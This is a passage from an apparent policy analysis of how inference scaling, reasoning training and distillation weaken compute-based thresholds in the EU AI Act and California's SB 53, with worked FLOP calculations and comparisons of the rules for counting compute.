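| Tasks with cheap checking | Up to 1,000,000× | Up to 1,000× | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–20× the tokens | About 3× | Calculated from Epoch AI |
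| GPQA Diamond at 70% | 14× the tokens | About 10× | Calculated from Ruiloba Portilla |

The ratio of tokens overstates the ratio of inference compute when the model that uses more tokens is smaller. Under a common rule, a developer with ten times the training compute uses about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. The model trained with less compute then needs only about a third of the FLOP per token, so generating 14 times the tokens takes between four and five times the inference compute. Real models often depart from that rule, so this is only a rough correction.

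Developers can also design a model for heavy inference from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula for choosing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of samples together. Halving the parameters lets a user draw twice as many samples for the same inference compute. When the formula accounts for this, the best model for a given training budget is much smaller than usual and trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. In the paper's experiments, models built this way consistently beat conventionally sized ones. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any sample was right, which favours small models that sample a lot. Still, two models with the same training compute, and so the same status under a compute threshold, may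 differ considerably in what they can do with a large inference budget.

### Ord's argument about deployment and training

Ord's essay argues that inference at deployment weakens training thresholds because it also raises capability, and proposes a rule of thumb for how much:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, using ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using five times the pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute should therefore perform about as well as a model trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The first model is below both the European threshold for systemic risk and the Californian one, and the second is above both.

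Nobody could use 10,000 times as much inference on every question. With the same chips, multiplying inference per task by 100 means completing 1% as many tasks, so Ord expects inference scaling to reduce a new model's immediate effect on the economy. But a user with only a few important questions could use 100,000 times the normal amount on each. Heavy inference therefore makes stolen or openly published models less useful for mass deployment, but it also means more models could reach a dangerous level of capability on a few tasks.

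Developers can also use inference during training. A developer might have a reasoning model produce large numbers of proofs and programs, keep those that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Ord thinks this would mainly revive pre-training, which developers had struggled to scale for lack of good data. In a more powerful version, the developer repeatedly boosts a model with extra inference and then trains a new model to give the boosted answers directly. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and after 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

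The effect on thresholds is harder to predict here. Ord reads the EU AI Act as counting inference used during training as training compute, so the total counted under the Act rises along with capability. But the Act requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the European market. A company could use this method to make large capability gains before outsiders knew, and the final model would keep those gains without needing long reasoning for each answer. Ord considered it an open question whether the method works for language models, and he had seen no lab use it successfully.

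Ord (2025) drew a milder conclusion in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an October revision of the February essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord had written of "breaking" the threshold strategy in February, but now wrote "complicate" instead. Ord also added that models trained with a lot of compute benefit from inference too, that the most capable models would probably still be among these, and that thresholds need not be abandoned.

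### MIRI's test of the two routes

Ruiloba Portilla set out to test both halves of the argument. The question matters more for MIRI than for existing laws, because its Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. (The analysis is Ruiloba Portilla's own and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.)

The data on deployment covered four benchmarks, which tested mathematics, science, expert knowledge and reasoning over long texts. For models from every half-year examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Groups of models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance needs both training and inference compute, that Ord's concern about deployment is weaker than it seemed, and that training thresholds remain useful.

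This conclusion holds even at Ord's exchange rate. A factor of 0.7 means that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, the same figure as in the MIRI post. The corrected figure of 1.2 is slightly more favourable to inference. The disagreement is about how far the exchange extends. Ord's example needs it to hold over three orders of magnitude of training compute, but the GPQA Diamond comparison supports only one. Even one is substantial for a legal threshold, since the European and Californian thresholds are one order of magnitude apart.

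The evidence is weak in places. Most companies don't disclose training compute, so the groups are based on estimates. The groups also mix models of different ages, so better methods could explain some of the differences between groups. And the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the longest range.

The post's evidence about inference during training is indirect. Relative to the size that would minimise training compute, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a fixed score fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Generating reasoning for a new model to learn from is therefore getting much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla calls this route a continuing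 challenge to thresholds but grants that the data can't show whether any company is running such a training loop. A company would need cheap inference to run one, but companies with millions of paying users want cheap inference anyway.

### A worked example with token efficiency

The model from the earlier examples has 100 billion parameters and used 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Suppose it normally writes 2,000 tokens per answer but needs 100 times as many to match a larger model on some class of problems. At Ord's rate, the larger model would have used about 25 times as much training compute, or 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Now suppose the smaller model becomes four times as token-efficient on these problems.

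| | Ordinary answer | Matching the larger model, before | Matching the larger model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 2,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Inference compared with an ordinary answer | 1× | 100× | 25× |
| Inference compute per answer | 4 × 10^14 FLOP | 4 × 10^16 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP |
| Answers from a daily budget of 10^21 FLOP | 2.5 million | 25,000 | 100,000 |

If the model writes its reasoning as one continuous text, relating each token to the earlier ones adds about 80% to the compute for the 200,000-token answer and about 20% for the shorter one. The shorter answer therefore uses about a sixth as much compute.

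The factor of 25 is measured against the old 2,000-token answer. If ordinary answers also shrink fourfold, to 500 tokens, matching the larger model still takes 100 times as much inference compute as an ordinary answer. That ratio is unchanged, but both the ordinary answer and the matching one are cheaper, and what a user can afford depends on the absolute price. Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, if only a large company could afford to match the larger model today, doing so would cost between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth as much in two years.

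Token efficiency doesn't by itself raise the score at which a model levels off. If the smaller model couldn't match the larger one with any number of tokens, greater token efficiency only lets it reach its limit with fewer tokens.

### Where the exchange stops

Extra inference helps most when the model can check whether it is making progress. In translation it has no test to run, and *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before translating lowered the quality score by slightly more than one point in an experiment on about 18,100 sentence pairs. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken.

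The broadest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The budget increases varied widely, so the last column converts each gain to a common scale.

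| Benchmark | Budget increase, total tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
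| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small because its budget increased only slightly. Performance on HealthBench levels off almost immediately. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

These scores also count the best answer a model submitted, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 25 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 if they weren't. Someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows can't give the model that feedback. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which sampling several answers and choosing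 one beats further training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

Repeated attempts help little when a task is very hard for the model. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, but one with a 0.01% chance would succeed only about 1% of the time. Thinking longer can't make up for missing skills either. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the two oldest models levelled off earliest on FrontierMath, while most of the later ones kept improving to larger budgets. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some number of parameters is too small for strong general work as an agent, however well its developer trains it.

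A model with more training compute can also think longer. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote 811 tokens on average beat a 14-billion-parameter model restricted to about 92. The larger model won once it could use 374 tokens, and by the formula for inference compute it still did about 20% less arithmetic per answer than the smaller one. A comparison in *Scale or Reason?* (2025) also favours size on multiple-choice questions, where an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. The gap narrowed on open-ended problems.

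Ruiloba Portilla found the same with two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times the training compute and scored higher at every budget. It also gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents. Each estimate of the gain per token comes from just two effort settings, so the sizes are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that inference compute replaces training compute best on easier problems, while regulators are mostly concerned with hard ones.

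### Success in cyber evaluations by token budget

Cybersecurity is an exception to that reassuring pattern because its tasks can be hard to complete even though a computer can check success immediately. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the testers doubled the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

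Performance followed a similar curve in longer exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau within that range. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this improvement.

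AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which takes a human 12 hours. AISI had reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so stronger models sometimes don't need the larger budget.

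AISI compared successive generations of models without giving their training compute, so its results don't yield an exchange rate between training and inference compute. If the newest models gain most from extra inference, large budgets widen their lead over older ones, and a threshold meant to pick out the leading models still works almost as well. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger becomes less reliable, because the level a model reaches depends on a budget that its users set. Over the past year, the frontier's time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, so a regulator relying on small-budget tests would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. In the March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

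## How the laws count reasoning training

Reasoning training happens before release and changes the model's parameters, so unlike inference, it counts toward the legal compute total in both Europe and California. A FLOP of reasoning training counts the same as a FLOP of pre-training. The two sets of rules differ on supporting work, such as generating practice material or building the models that grade answers, and some of that work appears in neither text.

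### The European count

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used in training. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that this wording would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable. That July, the European Commission (2025) interpreted the wording broadly in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, asking providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the Act as they describe and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

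The Commission relies on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, that gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. Reinforcement learning isn't among these examples, but it clearly counts because it updates the parameters. A different recital, which Open Future (2025) reproduces in a document from the consultation on the guidelines, also lists it as a method of training.

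Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. This matters for reasoning models because developers often generate many solutions and discard most of them. The rule doesn't apply to synthetic data that anyone can download, which a developer may not be able to tell apart from other public text.

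The guidelines also list compute that providers may leave out of the count. For reasoning models, the most important exclusion is the training of reward models, which are separate models that grade outputs during reinforcement learning. A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argues that the quality of this grading determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer could use a lot of compute to train such a grader, and none of it would count toward the graded model's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

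Failed experiments don't count either, nor does research that helps only through what people learn from it. A reinforcement learning run that a developer abandons and restarts with better settings is presumably excluded too, although the guidelines don't discuss that case. The excluded compute can be large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

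Neither of the Commission's lists includes using a model to filter or grade training data. This improves the finished model, so it seems to count under the general rule, but a provider could argue that it resembles ordinary data cleaning. The same doubt applies to newer kinds of training preparation. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers note that rules for counting FLOP don't neatly cover this work.

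### Training after release and by other companies

The Commission counts a large pre-training run and everything the provider later does to the resulting model as part of the same model. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring the model's total training compute, even after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. So a provider can't avoid the threshold by releasing a model early and doing the reasoning training afterwards.

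When another company does the training, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if its own compute exceeds a third of the original model's. The European Commission calls this test indicative, and its *General FAQ* describes it as a high threshold that exempts most fine-tuning.

This leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company doesn't become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer has no duty to count someone else's training. If it had done the same extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) discuss fine-tuning as one of four loopholes in compute-based laws, along with model reuse, model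 expansion and inference.

### California's shorter rule

California's law requires the compute total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It names reinforcement learning, which the European recital on cumulative compute does not, but it gives no guidance on most of the surrounding work, such as generating synthetic data. Because the word "include" leaves the list open, a regulator could argue that synthetic data belongs in the total, while a developer could answer that generating data doesn't modify any model.

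| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No mention |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | No mention |
| Running a reward model during reinforcement learning | No mention, but the general rule suggests that it counts | No mention, but arguably part of reinforcement learning |
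| Failed experiments | Need not count | No mention |
| Filtering data with a model | No mention, but the general rule suggests that it counts | No mention |

How a law treats synthetic data can noticeably change a model's compute total. According to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

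California also has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Under this wording, a company that adds 10^25 FLOP of training to someone else's model, itself trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, produces a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, because its own compute is far below 10^26 FLOP. No court has decided whether the Legislature intended this.

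### Teaching a model to be brief

Reinforcement learning takes more arithmetic per token than pre-training does. The model first generates a trial solution, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then learns from it, which takes another 6. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same accounting, with an optional further 2 for running a reference copy of the model, which developers use to stop the trained version from drifting too far. Without the reference copy:

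Reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens generated

The model in the earlier examples has 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Generating and learning from 10^11 tokens, at 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Tokens in reinforcement learning | Compute added | Legal total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 billion | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.08 × 10^24 FLOP |
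| 1.25 trillion | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The last row puts the model exactly on the European line, and any further training takes it over.

Suppose the developer used those 1.25 trillion tokens to train the model to answer in 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000, as in the earlier example. This saves 3 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 330 million answers, which a popular service can reach quickly. The model's legal total has gone up by 11%, even though the model now takes less compute to run.

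The developer could instead shorten the model's reasoning with less compute by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. With a million problems, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the chosen solutions average 5,000 tokens, fine-tuning on them takes only 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Together, the two steps add about 0.4% to the European total. In California, only the fine-tuning compute certainly counts.

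Counting the unclear items can also push a model over a threshold it is close to. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running the reward model, and recommends that researchers report this split as well as the total. In the example, a reference copy and a reward model of the same size as the main model would each add 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Counting both raises the total from 8 to 12, so the model would reach the threshold after about 830 billion tokens instead of 1.25 trillion.

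The Commission asks for less precision than this. It accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The whole reinforcement learning run in the table used less compute than that 30% margin.

### Why a FLOP of reasoning training can add more

Pre-training has diminishing returns. Each doubling of compute reduces loss by a roughly similar proportion, so adding 10% to an already enormous run barely changes the model. Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so a small addition could expand it greatly. If a developer had been using 0.1% as much compute for it as for pre-training, raising that to 10% gave the model a hundred times as much practice at solving problems while adding little to total compute. Reinforcement learning also concentrates on tasks that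 developers care about, whereas pre-training covers everything in the text.

The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers illustrated this in 2025 with models that are now old. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH level 5, while o1 at high effort scored 77% and 95%. They thought the reasoning training had probably taken less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores. They also cited DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

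The first comparison involves some guesswork because OpenAI hadn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or how much compute it took. SemiAnalysis, however, also reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. More seriously, o1 also thinks for much longer before answering, so part of the gain comes from inference compute. Reasoning training makes the long thinking useful, but a user who cuts it short gets less of the benefit. R1-Zero is better evidence about training because its base model is known, although its answers also grew longer during training.

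More recent data show an effect in the same direction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. However, Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

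There is a strong argument that these returns won't last. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn from every token in pre-training, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Developers could make such large increases at first only because they started with so little reinforcement learning.

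Combining this with Ord's earlier rule, that 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training, suggests that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about 2.2 times the pre-training. If reinforcement learning currently uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, the tenfold increase adds compute equal to 9% of pre-training, while getting the same gain from more pre-training would add 124%. If the two stages already use equal compute, the tenfold increase adds 900%, and more pre-training is much more efficient. The two options need equal compute when reinforcement learning is at about 14% of pre-training. This figure is very rough, since it multiplies two rules of thumb and treats the stages as independent, and some developers have gone well past it. But it suggests that a FLOP of reasoning training added the most when developers did very little of it.

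### The reinforcement learning share in 2026

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every developer was still spending only a small amount on the reinforcement learning stage, as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers reported later that year that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a stage that began at a tenth of pre-training would catch up within half a year. The pace can't have continued for long, because even at the slower end compute would grow more than 60,000-fold in two years.

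The clearest figure for 2026 is for Composer 1.5, a specialised coding model from Cursor. Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for the model took more compute than pre-training its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied, a consultancy, claims that the same is now true at the frontier laboratories generally, but a single coding model is weak evidence for that. *Signal to Noise* puts all post-training at 80% of compute, but that figure is second-hand and covers more than reinforcement learning.

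These shares also depend on whether people measure chip time or FLOP, which is what the laws count. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because it spends so much time generating text. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their rated speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour on the same chip yields half as many FLOP in reinforcement learning. If a developer used 80% of its chip time for reinforcement learning and the rest for pre-training, reinforcement learning would account for about 67% of the FLOP.

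The amount of compute that reinforcement learning adds can decide a model's legal status. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 34.7 billion active parameters, trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. The standard formula puts that training at 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would have to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 43% of that amount, for the model to reach the European threshold of 10^25. Adding a fifth, as in R1-Zero, would leave the model below the threshold, while a share like Composer's would put it well above.

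Counting that stage would also be hard. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then consolidated them into one model. If a developer merges the parameters of several models, the Commission counts the compute behind all of them, but if the developer trains a model to imitate them, the compute used to train them need not count. The Commission also treats everything a provider does after pre-training as part of one model's lifecycle, so it's hard to say which rule would apply to specialists that share a base model. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the Commission, identifies a need for standard methods of estimating compute for complex designs.

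Research hasn't settled how large reinforcement learning's share of training compute should become. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the share should grow as the total budget rises. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls. In practice, pre-training still improves models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI's measurements of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which show continued improvement at predicting unseen code. Reinforcement learning's share for the leading general models in 2026 remains unknown. It has probably grown a great deal since o1 and could be more than half.

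When reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute, the total is harder to predict, which weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds. The Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. A developer can plan pre-training precisely, but it has good reason to continue reinforcement learning for as long as scores keep rising, and Microsoft reports steady improvement over thousands of steps.

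### Whether a new number would be enough

The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers argue that regulators probably can't fix the problem by updating the threshold. Lowering it would restore the old link between compute and capability if better pre-training methods were the only change. But developers keep adding stages, each with its own return per FLOP, and nobody understands well how the stages interact. The writers still defend using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny, both for Heim and Koessler's practical reasons and because they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who use the most compute.

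The first argument is convincing for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Suppose one developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training only, and another spends 8 × 10^24 on pre-training and 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The second model will probably be far stronger at mathematics or programming, yet any threshold on total compute treats the two alike. Giving reinforcement learning extra weight would help only for a while, because its return per FLOP falls as developers do more of it.

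That decline also counts against part of the writers' case. They suggest that the distortion could grow as reasoning training takes a larger share of compute. If Ord is right about diminishing returns, the distortion per FLOP was greatest when the share was small. Developers have a reason to move compute to whichever stage gives the larger gain, until an extra FLOP adds about as much capability in either. The threshold would still need a new number, since a given total now produces more capability than it did in 2023, but the total would again be a reasonable guide to which developers are making the strongest models. A new technique with high early returns could make it a less reliable guide again.

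OpenAI's GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because post-training offered better returns at the time and OpenAI couldn't yet scale it up to GPT-4.5's level of compute. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably take more compute. So ranking models by training compute can fail for a model generation, even within one company, and a threshold used to select models for scrutiny has to be low enough to include the more capable model even when it used less compute.

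A compute total that includes reinforcement learning has an advantage over some alternatives. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer held to such a limit could keep improving its models through reasoning training, whereas the same training would eventually push the compute total over a threshold.

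European regulators have so far given priority to the compute threshold. An internal Commission note, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), put a review of the threshold among the year's tasks and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to how training compute is counted among the amendments that took effect in July.

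## Distillation from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP can gain skills that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26. The teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's legal total in Europe, and apparently not in California or New York either. Distillation can also transfer gains in reasoning token efficiency from a model above a threshold to one well below it.

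### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns only from the token that actually came next. In the older form of distillation, the developer runs the teacher over the same text and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The student's error at each position is

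Loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of the student's probability)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The teacher gives 60% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and 10% to "pot", while the student gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.99, and it falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's percentages equal the teacher's. The original text would only have shown the student the word "cup". The teacher also conveys that "mug" is half as likely and that "river" is not worth considering, so the student learns more from each token.

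This method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so the developer usually has to own the teacher or be able to download it. It is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. The teacher also has to process every token the student learns from this way, which can take more compute than training the student.

The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind paper gives DistilBERT as an early example. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Both are small models from before the chatbot era, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about long reasoning. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train BERT, which was necessary for the distillation. More recently, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

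### Training on the teacher's written solutions

The other form of distillation uses only text. The developer collects problems, has the teacher write out solutions with their reasoning, and discards the ones that fail a check. The student then trains on the remaining solutions as it would on any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who can query the teacher can do it, although some companies show users only a summary of their models' reasoning.

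DeepSeek made this method famous in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 alongside smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. The smaller models learned to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of their own. Soon afterwards, the s1 study got strong mathematics results by fine-tuning an open model on a small, carefully chosen set of solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. A plausible explanation is that the open model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the solutions mainly taught it to apply that knowledge step by step.

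Written solutions are efficient training data because they show the whole method. A student model that trains on a 5,000-token solution gets a training signal at every token, whereas simple reinforcement learning provides only one, based on the final answer. The student doesn't have to discover the method by trial and error because the teacher already did, and the compute used for the failed attempts is part of the teacher's training compute.

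The student also learns the teacher's reasoning patterns, such as how often to check a result. Predicting a solution includes predicting where it ends, so a student that trains on short solutions learns to stop early. A developer that keeps only the shortest correct solution to each problem therefore trains the student in both skill and token efficiency, without a length penalty.

The savings from shorter reasoning and a smaller network multiply. For example, if a teacher with 500 billion active parameters goes from writing 20,000 tokens per answer to 5,000, its inference compute falls from 2 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. A student with 20 billion parameters that also answers in 5,000 tokens uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP, a hundredth of the original amount. Shorter reasoning accounts for a factor of four and the smaller network for a factor of 25. Token efficiency alone did not change the teacher's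 legal status, but distillation passes that efficiency to a model trained with far less compute.

A student model can copy only so much from its teacher. A small network does less work in each pass, so it may need to write down steps that the teacher can skip. If the teacher's solutions are too short, the student may imitate their brevity without being able to solve the problems. The solutions also cover only the problems the developer chose. Thousands of programming solutions won't give a student its teacher's knowledge of virology, because facts missing from the solutions have to come from the student's own pre-training. High scores on the chosen tasks can therefore overstate how much of the teacher's ability the student has acquired. These limits only partly reduce the risk, since the chosen tasks may include the dangerous ones.

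### A 10^24 student with a 10^26 teacher

Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^26 FLOP. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed to run the teacher depends on the method. If the student trains on solutions the teacher writes, assume the teacher makes four attempts at each of a million problems, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. If the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, assume the teacher processes all 8.3 trillion tokens.

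| Use of compute | Written solutions | Matched probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Running the teacher | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total without the teacher's training | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total with the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP |

Without the teacher's training, both students are below even the European threshold. With it, both are above the American one.

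The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't require providers to count the compute used to train "parent" (teacher) models in distillation. They do require providers to count the compute used to generate private training data, including by running a teacher. The guidelines don't say whether a teacher's probabilities are training data, but the general rule that everything contributing to the model's capabilities counts suggests that they are.

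Under the European count, distillation can therefore push some models over the threshold. When a student learns to match its teacher's probabilities throughout training, the compute for running the teacher, divided by the compute for training the student, equals teacher parameters ÷ (3 × student parameters). A student trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross 10^25 if its teacher had more than 27 times as many parameters. Training on written solutions, which anyone with an account can obtain, adds only 4% in the example. A developer that uses a rival's model can't calculate this figure exactly because it doesn't know how many parameters the model uses, but even a tenfold error would leave the total at 1.4 × 10^24.

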